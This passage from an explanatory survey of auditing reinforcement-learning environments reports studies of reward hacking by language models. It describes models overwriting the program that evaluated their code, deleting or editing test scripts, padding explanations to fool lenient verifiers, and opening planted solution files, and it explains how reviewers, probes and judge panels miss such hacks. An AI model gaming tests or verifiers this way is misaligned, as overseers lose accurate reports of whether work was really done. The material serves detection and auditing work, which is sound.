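A planted word works on every task, but the faults in real test suites are usually narrower. A program that forgets to sort a list might pass the weak tests for one task but be useless for any other. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training on such faults makes a model worse.

In the MBPP study mentioned earlier, Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of the benchmark's tasks, using the original tests, about three per task, to determine the reward. A second copy trained on the same tasks, but its reward came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, recording the hypotheses and the standard for judging them before collecting the data.

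The model trained with the weaker tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but on tasks it hadn't trained on, it was only 0.20 points worse (90% confidence interval: 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse). This was well within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. The weak tests inflated the training reward without detectably harming the model's ability.

This is only partly reassuring, because training improved the held-out scores by just 1.6 to 2.9 points. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.7 points, which would be a substantial part of that gain.

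The false positives were also easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 completions per task from the starting model and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's leakiness was the share of completions passing the original tests that failed the stronger ones. If ten passed the original tests and four of those failed the stronger ones, the leakiness was 40%.

This score predicted where the false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the tasks identically.) On tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewards went to completions that failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

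A measured leakiness of zero doesn't prove that a task is safe. If only four of the 16 completions pass the original tests and all four also pass the stronger ones, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60%. Completions produced during training later exposed 74 leaky tasks that the first sample had missed. An auditor should take more samples on hard tasks, where few completions pass.

Some programs counted as false positives were not wrong, because the stronger tests had faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded cases and judged 47.57% to be wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The first estimate was 68.84%, and it fell as Zhang found more cases caused by faulty tests. This part of the study was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two models. For two other model families, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%.

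Zhang found little sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests. The share of rewards going to false positives was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models were already making most of the same mistakes. On the task with the largest persistent fault, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one that earned the reward. The share of false positives didn't grow in 800-step runs with the other two model families either, though the evidence was strong for only one of them.

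This differs from the collapse on "python" mainly because there was no general trick to learn. The word "python" earned reward on every task, but a wrong program that passes one task's tests earns nothing on the next. The experiment covered only small models and short tasks, though, and a more capable model might notice a gap that many weak test suites share, such as never testing an empty input.

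### Verifiers that are too generous

The studies discussed so far measured the true reward with a separate program or a stronger test suite. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task in which software can calculate the exact quality of a model's explanation for every rollout.

The model receives a request, such as an agent asking to use a tool, and a set of rules that either allow or block it. The model must identify which features of the request decided the outcome. There are ten features and 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true reward is high if the model cites all the relevant features and no others.

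The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with various faulty verifiers. One checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In two runs, the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6.

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start.

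| Verifier | Selection error | Reward at the end of training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.93 and 0.89 | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Checks that the cited features are sufficient | 20.8% | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.67 and 0.64 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.52 and 0.35 | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Checks only the decision | 50.4% | 1.00 | 0.71 |

(Where there are two numbers, they come from separate runs.)

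Random misreading did about as much damage as padding. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features corrupts about 80% of rollouts, so the noise was much heavier than 15%. A developer would probably have noticed the noisy runs because their rewards were poor. But the padded explanations earned almost perfect rewards while their true quality fell, so a developer could not have detected the problem from the reward.

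The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than padding, because it soon stopped affecting the model. Nearly every completion had the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. The researchers account for this with a simple formula:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here s is the selection error, u is the share of steps in which rewards within a group differ, and damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that gave too much reward on average and 0.77 for those that gave too little. The first kind therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking, presumably because the model can learn whatever behaviour earns the undeserved reward.

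These constants aren't reliable enough to predict the damage in another environment. When the researchers repeated the training with different software and models, generous verifiers again did more harm, but the loss from padding was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The formula is more useful as a reason to check whether a verifier ranks completions correctly. Adding 0.2 to every completion's reward doesn't affect GRPO, because it raises the group average by the same amount.

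### Hacks that return or come from training data

A model may give up on a hack early in training and return to it later. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its first attempts failed and it went back to legitimate solutions, but it later tried again and succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its rollouts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. This happened most readily when honest attempts rarely earned reward, which fits Prime Intellect's results. An auditor who sees attempted hacks disappear from the logs therefore can't assume that the problem is over.

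Models can also learn hacks before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often first train a model to imitate rollouts from a stronger one, which is called distillation. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, only 1.2% of these rollouts contained hacking. Two of the six models trained on them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

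Without distillation, two of eight models learned to hack, which is not very different from the proportion with distillation. The true performance of those two stopped improving but did not fall. With so few models, this is weak evidence about how often distillation causes hacking, but it does suggest that a small amount of bad data can make the consequences worse. A model can learn a hack it would never have produced on its own if the distillation data contains examples of it.

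### Putting an audit's findings in order

Suppose an audit has found five faults in an environment. The auditor has counted how often each fault leads to a wrong verdict in a large sample of completions from the starting model.

| Finding | Share of sampled completions affected | Likely effect | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge accepts blank answers on every task | 3% | Collapse | 1 |
| The agent can write to the file that stores its reward | None observed | Collapse if the model finds it | 2 |
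| An answer matcher accepts answers that are slightly too high | 4% | A plateau, or a habit of overestimating | 3 |
| Weak tests on 40 tasks each accept different wrong programs | 6% | Inflated reward, with little effect on other tasks | 4 |
| Random timeouts reject correct programs | 9% | Slower learning | 5 |

The order is almost the reverse of a ranking by error rate alone. Blank answers come first because the model already produces them, they are always wrong, and they earn reward on every task. The writable file comes next, even though no sampled completion used it, because sampling can miss rare behaviour and exploiting the file would earn full reward on any task, however difficult.

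The ranking could change if, for example, the tasks turn out to be so hard that honest attempts almost never pass. Wrong programs would then receive most of the rewards on those tasks, so the weak tests would matter more. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of all rewarded false positives, so it makes sense to rank the tasks individually too.

### Effects outside the training tasks

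A hack can affect work that the faulty verifier never graded. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that the model that learned to pad its explanations still cited nearly every feature when it was later tested on real access-control policies it hadn't seen before. Its overall score was the highest of any version tested, because the scoring formula happened to favour long lists on these policies. Only the separate score for precision, the share of cited features that were relevant, gave any sign of the padding.

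Other side effects are less obviously connected to the reward. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday" in forest stories, the word "iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points more common. The model seems to have changed the kind of story it told so that a day of the week would fit. Noisy rewards can also damage unrelated abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's score on a benchmark of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after it trained on mathematics with an uncorrected noisy verifier.

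Zhang cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which found that a model that learns to hack its reward can become broadly misaligned, meaning that it also acts against its developers' intentions in other situations. Zhang doesn't expect this result to carry over automatically to weak tests, because the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like honest attempts. Overwriting an evaluator is recognisably cheating in a way that forgetting to sort a list is not. Zhang's experiment didn't test whether this difference matters, but the difference is a good reason to take hacks that alter the verifier more seriously than their frequency alone would justify.

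Correcting the reward may not undo what the model has learned. Zhang describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a model trained with the correct reward hacked only 3% of the time but still had the underlying ability to hack.

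## Finding reward hacks in transcripts and training logs

Even a careful audit before training will miss some faults, and a model that makes hundreds of thousands of attempts may find them, so the auditor also needs to monitor the training run. Logs track numbers such as reward and length over time, while transcripts record what the model wrote and did in each rollout.

### What to record

The average reward is little help on its own, because it rises whether the model is learning the task or a hack. For each rollout, the auditor should also keep the task, the model checkpoint, the verifier's version, every component of the reward, the length, the reason the rollout ended, the tool calls with their results, and the final files. For files the agent shouldn't change, it is enough to store a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) before and after the rollout. If the two hashes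 differ, the file has changed.

The most useful extra number is an oracle score, from a stricter test suite or a more trusted judge, on a random sample of the same rollouts. The two scores have a simple relationship:

$$\text{share accepted} - \text{share correct} = \text{share wrongly accepted} - \text{share wrongly rejected}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 700 of 1,000 rollouts, but the oracle finds only 450 correct. The verifier must have wrongly accepted at least 250. Equal totals would not rule out errors, since 100 wrong acceptances and 100 wrong rejections would cancel out. The log should therefore count the two separately.

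The comparison between reward and oracle score has to continue for the whole run. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a fine-tuned judge. Its reward and oracle score diverged only around step 450, so a 300-step pilot run would have missed the divergence.

### Five warning signs

| Sign | Possible hack | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while the oracle score stays flat | The model has found a false positive | The oracle used harder tasks, or can't read a new answer format | Score the same rollouts with both |
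| Many completions are nearly identical | One template earns reward everywhere | The tasks share a short correct answer, or the model has become more confident | See whether the same text passes tasks with different answers |
| Completions suddenly get shorter | The model has stopped attempting the task | A new length penalty or an easier batch of tasks | Read the shortest rewarded completions |
| The model solves tasks thought impossible | It copied the answer or altered the verifier | The model improved, or somebody repaired the task | Read the first successful rollout |
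| Test files change | The model weakened the tests | The task asked for new tests, or the agent was tidying up | Rerun the original tests on the submitted work |

The training run that collapsed onto "Thought Process:" showed the second and third signs together, which is much stronger evidence than either alone. Success on a task labeled "impossible" is often ambiguous, because the label may only mean that earlier models failed. Success on a provably impossible task is clearer evidence. When rewards come from a rubric, the self-internalization gap may be another warning sign.

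These signs tell the auditor where to look. Deciding whether a particular rollout contains a hack takes a different set of methods.

### Held-out tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three detection methods with human review. They gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit all of it. They withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

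The first method flags a program that passes the visible tests but fails at least one hidden test. Adding up the results for the three agents gives 14 flagged programs:

| Human verdict | Flagged programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hack | 7 |
| Heuristic that handles only some inputs | 3 |
| Honest attempt | 4 |

Three of the honest programs were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues consider heuristics undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking. An example is a program that solves small inputs correctly but returns a fixed answer for large ones.

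The same results include seven hacks that the hidden tests didn't flag. Three failed the visible tests too. In training, such an attempt would earn no reward but would still be an early warning that the model had started trying to cheat. The other four passed every test. The hidden tests also came from the same pool as the visible ones and had some of the same gaps, so three of Claude's heuristics passed both sets.

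Nine of the 154 problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions. The agents hacked 22% to 44% of these and at most about 2% of the others. Nine is a small sample, but the difference suggests that when an auditor finds many hacks on one task, the task itself may be broken.

### File-change checks

The second method compares the test files before and after the rollout. In *EvilGenie*, it flagged only Gemini, which deleted the test script five times and edited it once. All five deletions came after the program had passed its tests, and Gabor and colleagues attribute them to a habit of cleaning up. They count the edit as a hack because it also removed a time limit, although the submitted program was correct and passed the original tests. A file-change check therefore detects changes reliably but doesn't show whether they affected the reward.

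It also misses every hack that doesn't change the files. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 rollouts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems. The environment had two versions, and the model could edit the tests in only one of them. In that version, the model changed the tests in 98.2% of the test-set rollouts with shortcuts.

One detector used 15 features of the structure of the submitted files. Its AUC, here the chance that it gives a random shortcut a higher score than a random honest attempt at the same problem, was 0.988 when the tests were editable. When they weren't, it was 0.500, no better than chance, presumably because the features mostly describe changes to the tests. Protecting the test files is still a good idea, but the auditor then needs a different detector.

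### Model reviewers

A language model can read a submission and judge whether it is a hack. *EvilGenie* gave its model reviewers the problem and the final program, but not the test cases or the rest of the transcript. GPT-5 missed two of about a dozen hacks by Codex and Claude Code and wrongly flagged three of roughly 300 other submissions. Several older models did about as well, though a dozen hacks are too few to rank the models.

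The reviewer's mistakes were mostly understandable. One false alarm was an honest program with an adjustable parameter. Two others were programs that calculated the right answer and then matched the number of decimal places the tests required. Both missed hacks were on a problem with an incorrect test case, which the reviewer couldn't see. Giving the reviewer the tests might have helped.

The true number of missed hacks could be higher, because people checked every flagged submission but only some of the unflagged ones. Contest problems also have short, self-contained solutions. On larger tasks, according to Gabor and colleagues, METR's reviewer missed the same share of hacks but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% in *EvilGenie*.

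Reviewers did much worse on the long transcripts in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). The benchmark contains 517 coding conversations, which average 26 messages each, and 268 of them include reward hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and three software engineers checked them. The best reviewer, GPT-5.2, had a macro-F1 of only 0.45 when it read one conversation at a time.

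F1 combines precision and recall in a single score. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for hacked conversations with the F1 for clean ones. On an evenly split set, a reviewer that flagged nothing would score 0.33 and one that tossed a coin would score about 0.5, so 0.45 is poor. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

In a sample of the verdicts that Deshpande and colleagues read, reviewers often cleared a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the work, or because the agent had openly described its shortcut. An auditor can tell the reviewer that neither fact rules out a hack. Reviewers should also read the beginning of a transcript, because in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first hacks occurred in the first quarter of the rollout.

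Using several models as reviewers may help less than it seems to. The three best models in Deshpande and colleagues' analysis agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, so a vote would have repeated many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding that nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

### Comparing many rollouts

An odd line of code is easier to notice beside ten attempts that don't contain it. Deshpande and colleagues tested this by giving reviewers groups of five or ten conversations, some hacked and some clean. GPT-5.2's macro-F1 rose to 0.63. The researchers also describe this figure as the share of hacks detected, but that share is recall, a different measure. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 percentage points in groups of ten.

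They also measured whether a reviewer that had noticed a hack could name its type. Scores ranged from 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical hacks, such as modified tests, and from 0 to 0.4 for hacks that depend on the purpose of the work, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. A reviewer with a low score might still have noticed that something was wrong, but its explanation would send the auditor looking for the wrong fault.

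Reviewers' ability to name hacks improved mostly when the group grew from one conversation to five, and growing it to ten added little. They also named hacks more accurately when 90% of the group was clean than when 25% was. This makes hacks harder to name as training proceeds, because a successful hack spreads until most of the rollouts contain it. The auditor can compensate by adding rollouts from the starting model to each group.

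These results may underestimate how well comparison works in training. The benchmark's conversations cover many different software projects, whereas GRPO already produces several attempts at the same task, and differences between those attempts should be easier to interpret. However, the conversations were synthetic, and hacks from a real training run may be harder or easier to recognise.

### Probes of internal activations

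A neural network turns its input into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict something about the model's behaviour. Running a probe requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has during training but an outside auditor may not.

In one version of the probe that Jiang and colleagues built, the procedure has four steps:

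1. Collect rollouts and label each one as a shortcut or an honest attempt.
2. Save the activations from two layers for every token that the model writes in its final turn.
3. Train the probe to give each token a score, and average the eight highest scores.
4. Test the probe on programming problems that it hasn't seen.

Averaging only the highest scores helps because a shortcut may take up only a few lines of a long program. Jiang and colleagues compared this probe with other detectors on the same rollouts.

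| Detector | AUC, all problems | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Added time per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B prompted to act as a reviewer | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 36 ms |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1 ms |
| Activation probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3 ms |
| Probe after a question about honesty | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 31 ms |
| Activation probes and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8 ms |

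For the fourth detector, the researchers appended a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and examined the activations at that answer. This worked well but required another pass through the model. The combined detector found 99% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts.

The detector that used the 22 file features, including how the program used the sample inputs and outputs, did almost as well as the one that used activations, at a third of the cost. But GPT-5.4, which labelled most of the rollouts, had access to some of the same features, and this may have inflated the detector's score. The labels seem fairly reliable. One person, with help from a language model, checked 305 of them and agreed with 97%.

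A more serious limitation is that the prompts invited cheating. They told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the version with read-only tests explicitly allowed it to return stored answers. With an earlier prompt that didn't mention this option, the model never cheated in 160 rollouts. A probe trained on permitted shortcuts may not detect a model breaking a rule.

Auditors should also label training examples by what the model tried to do, whether or not it worked. When Jiang and colleagues counted only successful hacks as positive examples, failed attempts to weaken the tests counted as honest work. On problems with editable tests, most of the detectors trained this way gave shortcut attempts lower scores than honest ones.

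*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) instead trains its detector on text from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of hacking and one control. This makes labelling easy, but the detector might learn to recognise the fine-tuned version rather than the hack.

A probe also needs new tests as training continues. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its accuracy during training. One of their probes detected 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged later.

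### Planting hacks that software can detect

All these methods leave some doubt about whether a rollout contains a hack. Planted hacks remove most of that doubt.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, used them in text-based games. Software sits between the model and the game, sees every action, and applies a fixed rule:

$$h(\text{observation}, \text{action}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the action triggers a planted hack} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

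For example, the designers hid a file containing the solution to a puzzle, and the rule returned 1 when the model opened the file. Other planted hacks included a bug in the game's code and a file with the opponent's instructions.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the idea to 89 realistic computing tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and hidden tests into a folder the agent can reach, and monitoring software logs every access to them. The researchers ran five models once on each task under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the model accessed the planted files.

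| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

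For most models, the general warning roughly halved the rate, and the specific warnings reduced it much further. However, a designer can give a specific warning only about a fault that someone has already found. Gemini's increase after the first warning may be due to chance, since each percentage comes from fewer than 90 runs.

The researchers describe their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking because the software can't detect hacks that don't involve the planted files, but this holds only if every access to those files is a hack. In the first column's runs, nobody had told the models to stay out of the folder, and the note inside described the files without forbidding anyone to read them. It is debatable whether Claude Opus 5 cheated in one such run, where it read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

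EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, deliberately builds the fault into the verifier instead. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a collection of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own exploitable verifier, along with a secure verifier for comparison. The difference between the two verifiers' rewards serves as a measure of hacking.

In an example training run with a Qwen 3 model, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs, which passed because the exploitable verifier had too few tests. The paired verifiers correctly found false positives, but someone still had to read the programs to learn which were deliberate exploits.

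### What planted hacks reveal about unplanned ones

Planted hacks are good for comparing checkpoints of the same model. If a model opens the hidden solution in 2% of runs at the start of training and 30% later, something has probably increased its tendency to cheat. Planted hacks can also test the other detectors. If software records 50 accesses to a planted file and a model reviewer flags only 20 of them, the reviewer is missing 60% of that kind of hack.

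They are much worse at predicting how often a model will find and use other faults. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28% of trajectories. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of trajectories but opened hidden solutions in only 10%. Models also rank differently on different benchmarks. Of four models that the researchers also tested elsewhere, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* and least often on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by satisfying tests that contradict the instructions.

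Models seem to differ in whether training on some hacks leads them to use others. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds, without asking them to hack. GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B used them in fewer than 5%. When the researchers asked for hacks, both models succeeded about 35% of the time, so Qwen could find exploits that it usually didn't use unprompted.

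A clean result on planted hacks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't exploit a real fault. Bercovich and colleagues' environments are a useful complement because nobody planted the faults in them for the experiment. Their collection includes versions of the transcripts with some content removed, so an auditor can check whether a detector still works without the more obvious clues.

Running planted hacks on saved checkpoints is safer than including them in training, because a model that copies a planted solution during training will earn reward for it and learn the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

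### HackDetector on GSO

GSO is a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster. A patch succeeds if the software still works and its speedup is at least 95% of an expert's. GSO's developers noticed that some patches passed by exploiting the tests, so they built a reviewer called HackDetector.

For each patch that passes, HackDetector collects the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short list of criteria that distinguish real improvements from hacks. GPT-5 reviews this material several times independently, and the majority verdict determines whether the patch is classed as a hack. HackDetector uses the share of verdicts that agree as a measure of confidence.

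It is useful to compare a model's patch with the expert's. In one case, the expert replaced a slow step in a Python library with a faster equivalent. A Gemini model instead deleted the feature that needed the step, so users could no longer save certain objects to a file. The patch passed because the tests didn't try to save one of those objects.

Across recent frontier models, the developers classified an average of 30% of attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, and only 1–5% also met the speed requirement. Most hacks were therefore too crude to affect the score, but when the developers penalised the rest, OpenAI's o3 fell from second place to sixth.

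The developers manually checked hundreds of hacks that HackDetector had flagged and used them to improve it. These checks are good evidence about its false alarms but not about the hacks it missed. The confidence measure can also miss errors, because if GPT-5 misinterprets a patch the same way every time, HackDetector will give a wrong verdict with high confidence.

### A triage order

Reading every transcript is impractical in a large training run, so it makes sense to start with checks that take very little time or compute and leave human review until the end.

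1. **Check every rollout automatically.** Compare the hashes of protected files, look for the same completion on tasks with different answers, and flag sudden changes in length. Simple features of the final files take about a millisecond per rollout.
2. **Run held-out tests or a stricter verifier on the rewarded rollouts.** If this is too slow, use a random sample of them.
3. **Add an activation probe if one is available.** Use its scores to decide what to read first, not as verdicts.
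4. **Have a model review every flagged rollout and a random sample of the rest.** Show it several attempts at the same task, including some from the starting model. Don't tell it which rollouts passed, a precaution that Cursor also took in its review.
5. **Have a person read a sample from each group.** This should include rollouts that the automatic checks and the model reviewer both cleared, as well as those on which they disagreed.

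The auditor should write an automatic check for each confirmed hack, and can run it on all the earlier rollouts as well as new ones. Roth and colleagues found that a model that had hacked one game almost always hacked again in later games of the same session, so the rest of a transcript that contains one hack is also worth reading closely.

Suppose a run produces 100,000 rollouts and the automatic checks flag 5,000. The model reviews those and 2,000 of the others, and a person reads 200 flagged rollouts and 100 chosen at random from the 95,000 unflagged ones. If none of those 100 contains a hack, then by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the hack rate among unflagged rollouts is still about 3%, or roughly 2,850 undetected hacks.

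## What automatic detection cannot establish

Reading 100 unflagged rollouts can't rule out thousands of undetected hacks, and few teams can read many more. Software could read more of them, but it would have to recognise wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If a program could always do this, the developer would use it as the verifier. An automatic audit therefore depends on an oracle, a measure of correctness that is more trusted than the verifier but still imperfect.

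The oracle can be slower than the verifier, and therefore better, because the auditor runs it on only a sample of completions. But a disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong. In Zhang's study of weak tests, only about half of the programs that failed the stronger tests were wrong. If the oracle and the verifier agree, both may have missed the same mistake.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the "gold" judge the researchers were using to measure true quality.

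### Proving that a task is hackable, and failing to prove that it's safe

An auditor needs only one example to prove that a task is hackable. The program that returned the middle element of an unsorted list passed all its tests, yet it gives 1 as the median of [3, 1, 2] instead of 2. Anyone can confirm the error in seconds without trusting the software that found it.

To prove that a task is safe from reward hacking, an auditor would have to show that the verifier rejects every wrong completion. This is possible when a submission must be a single letter from A to D, because the auditor can try all four. Programs, proofs and essays have far too many possible completions to try, so when an audit finds no wrong completion that passes, the attacker may only have been weak. In Rajan's audit, a stronger attacker got wrong patches past the same tests on many more tasks.

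The rule of three can at least put a limit on the error rate. To see where it comes from, suppose the auditor draws n wrong completions independently from some source, and the verifier rejects them all. If the verifier accepts a share p of completions from that source, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

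| Wrong completions, all rejected | 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if the verifier accepts at most 1% of wrong completions, a model can still hack it often. If a model submits 100,000 similar wrong completions during training, the verifier could accept about 1,000 of them.

The bound also covers only the kind of completion the auditor tried. A verifier that rejects 300 off-by-one answers may still accept blank ones. Probes that look alike can give very different results. The judge General-Verifier usually accepted "Thought process:" on one set of mathematics problems but almost never accepted "Solution". An auditor who submitted only "Solution" to 300 of those problems would have had about a three in four chance of seeing every one rejected.

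The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of verifier errors in groups of eight rollouts for the same task, where the errors had a correlation of 0.53. (A correlation of 0 would mean that they were independent, and 1 that the verifier erred on all eight or none.) If k trials have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

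$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Eight trials on the same task with a correlation of 0.53 give as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent trials. If false positives are equally correlated, eight wrong completions on each of 300 tasks give as much information as about 510 independent trials, not 2,400. This raises the upper bound on the false-positive rate from about 0.1% to about 0.6%. Part of the measured correlation may reflect differences in task difficulty, but spreading a fixed number of wrong completions over more tasks is still safer.

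### When most alarms are false

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches nearly all hacks. Suppose 1% of a training run's 10,000 rollouts contain hacks, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest rollouts. It would then flag 90 hacks and 495 honest rollouts, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
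| Honest rollouts | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (about 15%) are correct, because honest rollouts outnumber hacks 99 to 1. On a benchmark where half the rollouts were hacks, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A good benchmark score can therefore be very misleading about how the detector will perform in training.

Catching the last ten hacks would barely help, because only 100 of 595 flags (17%) would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 48%.

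The share of this detector's flags that are real also rises as a hack spreads, from less than 2% when 0.1% of rollouts contain hacks to 89% when 30% do. The flags are therefore least reliable when the hack is new, which is when the developer could stop it most easily.

Nor can the auditor take the share of flagged rollouts as the hack rate, which in this example would give 5.85% instead of 1%. A standard correction is

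$$\text{hack rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The estimated rate of reward hacking here is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But small mistakes in the detector's assumed error rates can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor assumed a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be about 2.2%, more than twice the true figure. The auditor can measure those error rates only with rollouts that somebody has already labelled correctly.

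### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several model judges may be more reliable than asking one. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would rarely be wrong on the same answer, and it would be extremely rare for all of them to be wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine language models from seven developers. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula above, their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. On two similar datasets and a test of which answer people prefer, the nine votes were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes.

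All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The obvious remedies achieved little:

- **Adding judges** would never raise the total above about 2.6 votes at this level of correlation.
- **Choosing judges from different developers** didn't make them independent. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a correlation of 0.60. At that level, a second judge adds only about a quarter of a vote.
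- **Asking the judges to reason before answering** lowered the total to 1.9 votes.
- **Weighting or combining the votes differently** closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, leaving aside one method that was too unstable to rely on.

The majority vote was never clearly better than the best single judge, but an auditor would need correct labels to know which judge was best.

Some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion, since people often disagreed about these statements too. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli didn't test code review or reinforcement learning, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

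Theory also suggests that large panels of judges can be misleading. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* shows that a method that treats votes as independent can keep making a fixed share of errors as the panel grows, even if every judge is better than chance. In the same situation, the best possible method makes fewer and fewer errors, but it must account for how the judges' mistakes are related.

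Human labels are hard to replace for a similar reason. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can let it reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels would still need at least 500.

### Errors that get harder to spot as models improve

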